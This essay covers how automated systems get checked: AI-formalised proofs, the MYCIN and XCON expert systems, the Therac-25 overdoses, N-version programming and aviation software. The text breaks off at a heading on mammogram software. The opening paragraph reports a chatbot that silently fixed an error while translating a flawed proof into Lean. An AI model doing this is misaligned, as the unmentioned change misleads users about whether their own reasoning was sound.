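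Even a paper with a complete formal proof may need a reader. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a wrong proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot corrected the factors without mentioning it and returned a valid Lean proof, which could have left the user believing that the original argument was sound.

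Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the bound in the written paper is stronger than the one proved in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not say that the paper's stronger bound is wrong. But mathematicians often use more from a paper than its main theorem, and anyone who borrows this step is relying on a claim that no machine has checked.

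Some mathematicians now formalise their own papers, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. Others want to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. One risk is that haste could leave definitions unchecked. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

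## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

Doctors can rarely reason with the certainty of a Lean proof, in which each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. When a patient has meningitis, the doctor has to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, using signs that only make some organisms more likely than others. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University tried to capture this kind of judgement in a program called MYCIN, an early expert system built from rules that specialists supplied. MYCIN did well in a careful test, but no hospital ever used it. In 1980 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation began using another expert system, called R1 or XCON, to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered. XCON became part of the daily work of Digital's factories, although it made more mistakes than the company had expected.

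### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives one rule for an organism that the laboratory has not yet identified. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, the group that includes *E. coli*.

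The 0.8 is a certainty factor that a specialist attached to the rule. Certainty factors run from −1, for a disproved statement, to 1, for a certain one. Facts about a patient also had certainty factors. In Shortliffe's example, the organism is gram-negative with certainty 1, rod-shaped with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. MYCIN took the lowest of these, 0.6, as the certainty that all three conditions held, and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so each new piece of evidence removed part of the remaining doubt.

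MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and checked the rule's conditions, using further rules or asking the doctor when it lacked a fact. It treated a condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as false, which spared the doctor questions about remote possibilities but could also discard weak evidence. For example, two rules that each gave 0.1 for streptococcus combined to give 0.19, which was too low for MYCIN to consider it.

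Roughly, a factor of 0.8 meant that the evidence removed 80% of the doubt. If a doctor had put the chance of an infection at 20%, such evidence would raise it to 84%. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers concede that the numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to ignore a conclusion, and that their attempt to justify them with probability theory was flawed. But when two members of the team tried a wide range of values, MYCIN's decisions barely changed, so anyone checking the program had to concentrate on the content of the rules.

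### What an explanation let a doctor check

Doctors could ask MYCIN why it wanted a piece of information. If it had asked whether an organism was aerobic, it would explain that the organism's stain and shape were already established and that, if the organism was also aerobic, it probably belonged to the enterobacteriaceae. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, thought such explanations were necessary because the doctor would often be responsible for the treatment and could not be expected to understand the whole program.

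MYCIN's explanations let a doctor catch a wrong entry, such as a misread stain, and a doctor who knew the subject could object to a rule. Doctors could therefore inspect the method one case at a time, which was impossible with COMPAS because its calculations were secret.

MYCIN did not give doctors the justification for its rules. It stored definitions, such as that all *E. coli* are gram-negative, in the same form as causal facts, such as that streptomycin can cause deafness. A chance association would have looked the same. The developers gave the example of a hospital where left-handed people happen to have had more *E. coli* infections. Stanford researchers who built a tutoring program on MYCIN's rules found that students needed to know some of the causes behind the rules to understand and remember them.

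An explanation also couldn't reveal a missing rule, because it listed only the rules that MYCIN had used. Buchanan counted this among the general limits of expert systems, which contained little information about where their expertise ended. Five years later, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) made the same complaint about systems like MYCIN in *Expert Systems*. MYCIN's developers hoped to help doctors with limited experience of particular infections, who were the least likely to notice a missing rule.

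### Three evaluations

To test the advice itself, the developers needed a standard of correctness. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why they did not just use the organism that the laboratory eventually found. If MYCIN recommended drugs for four likely bacteria and the patient turned out to have a rare fifth one that no specialist expected, it would be odd to call the advice wrong. Recovery was no better a standard, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug.

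The evaluators therefore counted MYCIN as correct if experts agreed with it, even if both were wrong. MYCIN's rules came largely from specialists in infectious disease, so judges from the same specialty would probably approve any mistake the whole specialty was making.

Shortliffe ran the first study for his 1974 dissertation. Five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75% of it. They complained that a printout of questions and answers gave them little feel for the patients. They also knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a different, perhaps stricter, standard than they would a colleague. Because the specialists worked where the program was built, critics wondered whether doctors elsewhere, with other prescribing habits, would agree.

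In a second study in the mid-1970s, the developers gave the patients' charts to ten judges, five of them from outside Stanford. They paid a small fee to speed things up, but some judges still took more than a year. Approval was again about 75%, and the judges again knew the advice came from a computer. One objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The developers had wanted 90% approval before they let doctors use MYCIN. They couldn't tell whether 75% meant that the program was mediocre or that specialists would have been just as critical of each other.

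In the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979), the judges did not know who had written each prescription. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules chose ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every case from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

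| Prescriber | Judgements of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases that most judges accepted, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
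| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty members. Buchanan notes that the differences between MYCIN and the Stanford specialists were not statistically significant, so the result supports the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The student's low score suggests that the judges could tell good prescribing from bad. The doctors who had treated the patients tied with MYCIN on majority approval and, like MYCIN, missed no treatable organism, but they used more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

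Ten cases are too few to reveal occasional failures. A program that missed a treatable organism in one case out of ten would have a 35% chance of missing none in the test. The physician had picked varied and difficult cases to cover more of the program, so the 65% does not estimate how MYCIN would have done with ordinary patients. The cases were also retrospective, so somebody had already collected the relevant facts and written them up. On a ward, a doctor would have had to examine the patient and decide what to type in. Yu and colleagues report that tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no scores for these.

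### Judges who disagree

MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, but such a verdict can mean little. In one of these cases, the patient had meningococcal meningitis and MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight judges had chosen the same treatment. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's prescription, so it fell one vote short.

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the data to see how often the judges agreed. On average, two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription 59% of the time. That is not much better than chance. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%, and two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Letsinger's figure may exaggerate the disagreement a little, because the ten prescribers often made the same recommendation, so one dispute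 could count several times.

The judges also contradicted themselves at times. In 15 instances a judge rejected a treatment identical to his or her own recommendation, and in 22 a judge gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. Some judges had probably reacted to the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

Letsinger then treated the judges' own recommendations as further entries in the test. The other judges accepted about 70% of them, though the judges may have had an unfair advantage, because they could look at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. If leading specialists approve only 70% of each other's choices, probably no one could have reached the 90% that MYCIN's developers originally wanted. Agreement with experts can show that a program is about as good as they are, but it is a poor test of whether the program is better. When MYCIN and a judge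 disagreed, the study could not show which was right, and adding more judges would only have shown which opinion was more common.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The developers had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978, a year before the blinded study appeared in print. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the decision to what they had learned about introducing such a program in practice, not to the quality of its advice. The developers had drawn up nine stages for developing an expert system, from first design to general release. MYCIN reached the fourth, a formal test of its decisions, but not the fifth, a test of whether its intended users would accept it.

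There were good reasons to expect trouble at that stage. MYCIN asked its questions in its own order, and a doctor who saw that a line of questioning was pointless could not cut it short by volunteering the decisive fact. The doctor also had to type the answers, when many doctors were not used to keyboards. The rules covered bacteria in the blood and meningitis, a small part of what a hospital treats, and someone would have had to keep updating them as new drugs and research appeared. Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal implications and the effect on patients as unanswered questions.

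There was no lag in checking MYCIN's results, because doctors never came to rely on them. Its developers tested it before anyone used it, whereas some later medical software was tested only after it was in use.

### XCON at Digital

Digital let its customers choose the parts of their computers. Buyers of a VAX-11/780, one of its larger machines, could pick from about 420 components, and a typical system had around 90, so nearly every order was different. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Employees called technical editors reviewed each order and diagrammed where every component went. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed.

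John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on R1, which Digital called XCON, in December 1978. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) prints one of its rules. If the program is fitting modules into a cabinet, the next module is a certain type of terminal interface, and enough slots of the right kind are free, it must check that there is also panel space for the module. A typical order took about 1,000 such steps. Unlike MYCIN, XCON did not need to weigh evidence, and its results were much easier to judge because the parts of a computer either fit together and work or they don't.

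In October and November 1979 Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all but two in details that the human editors did not normally work out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the mistakes during the test. Digital was impressed and put XCON to work in January 1980. Many people there expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

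It did not come close that year. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 had become XCON's supervisor, checking each diagram before technicians built anything from it. From May 1980 supervisors reported problems on a standard form, and by December they had filled one in for about 40% of orders. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups:

- wrong descriptions of components
- wrong rules
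- missing rules
- mistakes in the order data that people had entered
- misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem, where XCON had been right

Only the first three were faults in XCON or its database, so by this breakdown it got roughly 24% of orders wrong. The 12 mistakes in 50 orders from the 1979 test also come to 24%, or less if some orders contained more than one. Correcting those 12 had evidently done little for later orders, which were also becoming more complex. McDermott attributed this to XCON having been run on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The test had shown how often XCON failed, but Digital wrongly expected that fixing the failures it had found would prevent most of the others.

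People relied on XCON from 1980, and by the end of that year all of Digital's American assembly plants were using it. Supervisors checked its diagrams from the first month, so the lag between reliance and checking was close to zero. The 1979 test would not have been an adequate check by itself. Digital could learn from mistakes in use because a supervisor could usually stop a bad diagram before it did any harm, and one that slipped through would waste money and time. A hospital using MYCIN would have had less room to learn this way.

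### What upkeep cost

XCON's rule base kept growing. The later figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital employee, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987).

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | 250 | First version, for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added, ready for Digital's test |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten, with duplicate and unnecessary rules removed |
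| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | Extended to all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

Only about 100 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed. The others let XCON do new things, such as planning where to put the cabinets in a customer's computer room.

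Digital set up a group of 12 people to maintain the program. The programmers among them needed about three months to become proficient in its language, and Polit recalls that the group needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain XCON on its own. The company later created a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

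By 1987, changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules a year meant revising about 60 every week. For comparison, Buchanan cites the computer scientist Donald Michie's estimate that the rule base of his own expert system grew by about two rules a week once errors had been corrected. According to Soloway, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. McDermott had written in 1981 that a program is finished when it has no bugs but an expert is finished only at death, and had warned that the work would never end.

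### Checking the rules against each other

Nobody could keep hundreds of rules in mind, and a new rule might conflict with an old one that somebody else had written. In the 1980s researchers built programs to look for such problems. Stanford had one for ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN that advised on cancer treatment, and engineers at Lockheed wrote another called CHECK. Both programs compared rules on the same subject and looked for combinations of conditions where the rules conflicted, repeated each other or gave no answer.

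Suppose an expert system has three rules for a drug that can damage the blood (the rules are invented):

1. If the white cell count is low, withhold the drug.
2. If the white cell and platelet counts are both low, withhold the drug.
3. If the platelet count is low, give half the dose.

A checker can list every combination and see which rules apply:

| White cells | Platelets | Rules that apply | Result |
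| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | 1, 2 and 3 | Contradiction: withhold the drug or give half |
| Low | Normal | 1 | Withhold |
| Normal | Low | 3 | Half dose |
| Normal | Normal | None | Gap |

Rule 2 is also redundant, because rule 1 already covers it. The checker needs no medical knowledge to find these problems, but a person has to decide what to do about them. The list of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce over a million, and many of the apparent gaps will be combinations that never occur in a real patient.

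Certainty factors made the comparison harder. Two MYCIN rules could point to different organisms without contradicting each other, since each only added some evidence. The developers also often wrote overlapping rules deliberately, so that MYCIN could still reach the right conclusion if a test result was missing or one rule was wrong. But when all the results were available, MYCIN might count the same evidence twice. An editing program could spot rules that used the same term, but a physician had to notice when two differently named signs had the same cause. Buchanan thought that, apart from blatant contradictions, most conflicts were too subtle for a program or an engineer to catch. So only one physician at a time was allowed to change MYCIN's rules.

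A rule base can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. Replacing the three rules above with a single rule that gives everybody the full dose would remove every contradiction, gap and redundancy. A checker also tests only the conditions that appear in the rules. If the safe dose depends on the patient's kidneys and no rule mentions them, the table will still look complete.

Finding errors like these requires real cases. MYCIN's developers recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, to check that a new rule had not spoiled answers that used to be right. But this protects only answers that someone has already judged correct.

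XCON had a fault that no comparison of its rules would have revealed. About 20% of the orders reaching the factory lacked necessary parts, which XCON added. In July 1980 a plant manager told McDermott that this made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, the plant assembled what it could from the ordered parts and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not build from a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott was shocked, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for developing XCON. He and two colleagues wrote about 50 more rules so that XCON configured each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that needed them.

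## Software that controls dangerous machines

At Digital, a supervisor could check each of XCON's diagrams before anyone built a computer from it. But a radiation machine can harm a patient in less than a second if its software sets the beam wrongly, so the check has to be inside the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

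### What the software replaced

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, made the machine. It could treat shallow tissue with electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing reduced it to a safe level.

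The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that guarded against unsafe operation, whatever the computer did. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and left more of the checking to software. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from the older models. AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that testing had reduced them. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but gave no justification for the figure.

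On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed in a prescription and noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key a few times and started the beam. Inside the machine, the sequence was roughly this:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the software recorded that the prescription was complete.
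2. One routine read the mode as X-ray, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began setting a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds.
4. Another routine, running at the same time, read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first routine looked for changes only at the start of the magnet setting, so it missed hers and kept the X-ray settings.

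The software did not compare the two settings. The screen showed the prescription as verified, and the machine turned on the beam. It then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units prescribed. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

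The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, so a practised operator was more likely to trigger it than an engineer running tests. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first accident.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. Leveson and Turner explain that the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. The Therac-20's good record was evidence that its circuits worked, but little evidence about the quality of the code AECL had reused.

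### How AECL answered the reports

| Accident | Estimated dose, in rads | AECL's first response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The beam could not have failed to spread |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the failure |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower | No malfunction or operator error could have done it |
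| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible, so perhaps an electrical fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to about 25,000 | Could not reproduce the error until the hospital explained how |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Found the hardware in order, then discovered a second software fault |

After Hamilton, AECL changed the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. It admitted to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it only suspected the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's physicist ruled out an overdose, partly because of AECL's safety claim. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton.

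Fritz Hager, the Tyler hospital's physicist, found the cause. After the second accident there, he took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. As a temporary fix, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA complained that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger.

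The second accident at Yakima had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added 1 to the counter, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. AECL was still negotiating its corrections with the FDA nine months after Tyler. AECL's quality assurance manager said the planned changes would have prevented this overdose, but no clinic had them yet.

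In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise clinics to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. An FDA official wrote that it was impossible to find all the ways the software could fail. The final corrections therefore included a circuit that stopped the beam after a single abnormal pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985.

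AECL also paid an outsider to inspect the code. The inspection found no faulty path in the parts that controlled the beam's energy and spread, but the code was too complex for this to give much confidence, so AECL added hardware interlocks there too. Clinics had relied on the machine since 1983, but it had no adequate check until these safeguards arrived between 1987 and about 1989, four to six years later. But thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those as well.

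### Programs that vote

The Therac-20's circuits worked as a check because they did not share the software's faults. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of UCLA proposed that other programs could provide the same protection. In their method, N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, a computer runs them all on the same input, and the system acts on the majority answer. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm unless a second fails at the same time.

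If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are unrelated, any given pair will fail together once in a million runs. Three versions form three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a million runs, over 300 times less often than a single program. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs would need less testing, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

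By the mid-1980s engineers were using a simpler form, with two programs and no vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used a similar design around Gothenburg, where a difference turned the signals red. This approach suits systems that can stop safely. But if both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the system keeps running.

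### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

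Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual count was about ten times as high, roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

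The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university would not by themselves explain them. Some of the faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Baily had similarly repeated another computer's mistake over the star χ Cephei without copying anyone.

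Programs can even fail together without containing the same mistake, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program gets a random 10% of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But they both fail on 1% of the hard inputs (10% of 10%), which is one input in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA published a theory of this kind in 1985.

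### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and several former students argued that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" instead of N-version programming as they practised it. They objected that the work was a small class assignment, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the project had no development standards or proper rules for communication. In their own experiment, six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. They found 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical.

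Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that this count was irrelevant. A voting system breaks down when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are similar, and the UCLA team had not published a test for such shared failures. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had often caused programs to fail on the same input. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. The one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults that coincided with a beginner's.

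They also argued that the charge about diversity applied to the UCLA programs, whose specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, leaving them less room to differ. Programs that vote on intermediate results have to calculate the same intermediate results, which limits how different they can be. NASA later ran an experiment with 20 programs, using a method close to UCLA's and with one of the critics on the team, and its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

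The critics were right that one small problem could not settle the matter, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. They concluded only that the assumption failed for this problem, and that designers of critical systems should not rely on calculations that depended on it. The critics also had a point about method, since Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that later teams with stricter procedures produced fewer shared faults, two in each of two experiments compared with eight in Knight and Leveson's. He adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case because it joins many conditions with "or". When one condition is true, it hides an error in another, so errors in different programs tend to appear on the same inputs.

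Voting still reduced failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the Knight–Leveson data that the average group of three programs, deciding by majority vote, failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the gain would have been about 640 times. In NASA's data the gain ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on conditions such as simulated sensor failures. The two sets of data gave opposite results on whether better programs gain more or less from voting, so Littlewood and colleagues could not tell in advance which to expect. An engineer choosing between three ordinary programs and one very carefully made program therefore has no general rule to follow.

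### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

The main practical objection to N-version programming was always the cost of writing everything several times, which AI coding agents have nearly eliminated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents from five suppliers, running 23 models, and asked each model for a program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million more cases.

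More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different language or supplier did not prevent these shared failures, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is often much bigger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

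Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs. The groups averaged 131 failures per million cases, against 387 for single programs, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But the gain is only about threefold, and much of it comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting did not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs made it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

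| Experiment | Programs | How many times less often a group of three failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson, students | 27 | 19 |
| NASA | 20 | 2 to 64 |
| University of Iowa and Rockwell, stricter procedures | 12 | 13 |
| Ron and colleagues, coding agents | 48 | 3 |

On the same specification, voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students'. The agents mostly wrote better programs, and the failures that remained were largely common to many of them. The result covers only one problem, whose specification has been public for forty years, and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the result gives no sign that inexpensive versions fail independently, and language models also make similar errors when they judge each other's answers. None of the programs by OpenAI's Codex failed, so picking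 one of those would have beaten the average vote. The acceptance tests could not have identified them as better, since all 48 programs had passed.

### A billion hours

All these experiments could measure coincident failures because the programs failed fairly often. Software on an airliner must fail far less often. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures of critical systems be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion hours of operation. A single machine would have to run for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

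Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, examined ways around this problem. The obvious one is to run many copies at once. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

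Testing software without seeing a failure puts only a weak upper limit on its failure rate. As a rule of thumb, after T hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 failures in T hours. AECL told its customers that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning this turned out to mean 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had never failed in that time, this would have supported only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours, far above the tiny probabilities in AECL's safety analysis.

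Another approach is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose first version failed on 98% of inputs and whose sixth failed on fewer than one in 1,000. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach the required level. Each fault is rarer than the one before, and finding the last one alone would take some 22 billion tests. If the program handles one input a minute and testing runs a thousand times faster, those tests would take 42 years.

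The remaining option is to have several programs vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, a rate that testing can measure, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But nobody can confirm independence at these levels. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair will fail together once in ten billion hours, but the true figure might be once in ten million, a thousand times worse. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure in either case. Knight and Leveson could disprove independence for programs that fail often, but an experiment to prove it for programs that almost never fail would take too long to run.

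The argument concerns testing a program from outside, as a black box. It does not rule out proving mathematically that the code meets its specification, an alternative Butler and Finelli mention. A program may well be that reliable without anyone being able to measure it, so the argument does not mean that aircraft software is bad.

### What regulators accept instead

Aviation authorities judge software largely by how the manufacturer developed it. The usual standard, DO-178C, grades each program by the harm its failure could cause. At the strictest grade, the developer must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that cover it, and show that the tests exercised each condition in every decision. People other than the author must also check much of the work. Meeting the standard does not establish how often a program will fail.

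This evidence shows that the developer took care and that the code meets its requirements, but it does not show how far the failure rate is from one in a billion hours. Care does reduce faults, as Bishop reports from the University of Iowa and Rockwell experiment, where a second round of acceptance tests cut the remaining faults from about 0.5 to 0.05 per thousand lines of code.

It is also weakest where the requirements are wrong. In a project that Bishop describes, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor, with good quality control. The faults found by comparing the finished programs all came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, not from design, and two of them were common to two programs. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents had come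 from requirements that left something out or mishandled a particular situation.

Experience in service adds evidence slowly. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours, and any change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier hours.

How long checking lagged in aviation depends on what counts as adequate checking. The first version of the standard appeared in the early 1980s, when airliners were beginning to depend on software for critical functions, so checks on the development process hardly lagged. If adequate checking means showing that software meets the authorities' own figure of one failure in a billion hours, the lag has lasted more than forty years and continues.

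## Computer-aided reading of mammograms

Software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer, is much easier to check than airliner software, which fails too rarely for anyone to measure its failure rate. Mammogram software makes mistakes every day, and many of the cancers it misses come to light within a year or two. Yet the first such program had been on the American market for almost nine years before anyone published a large study of what it did in ordinary clinics.

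### What the software did

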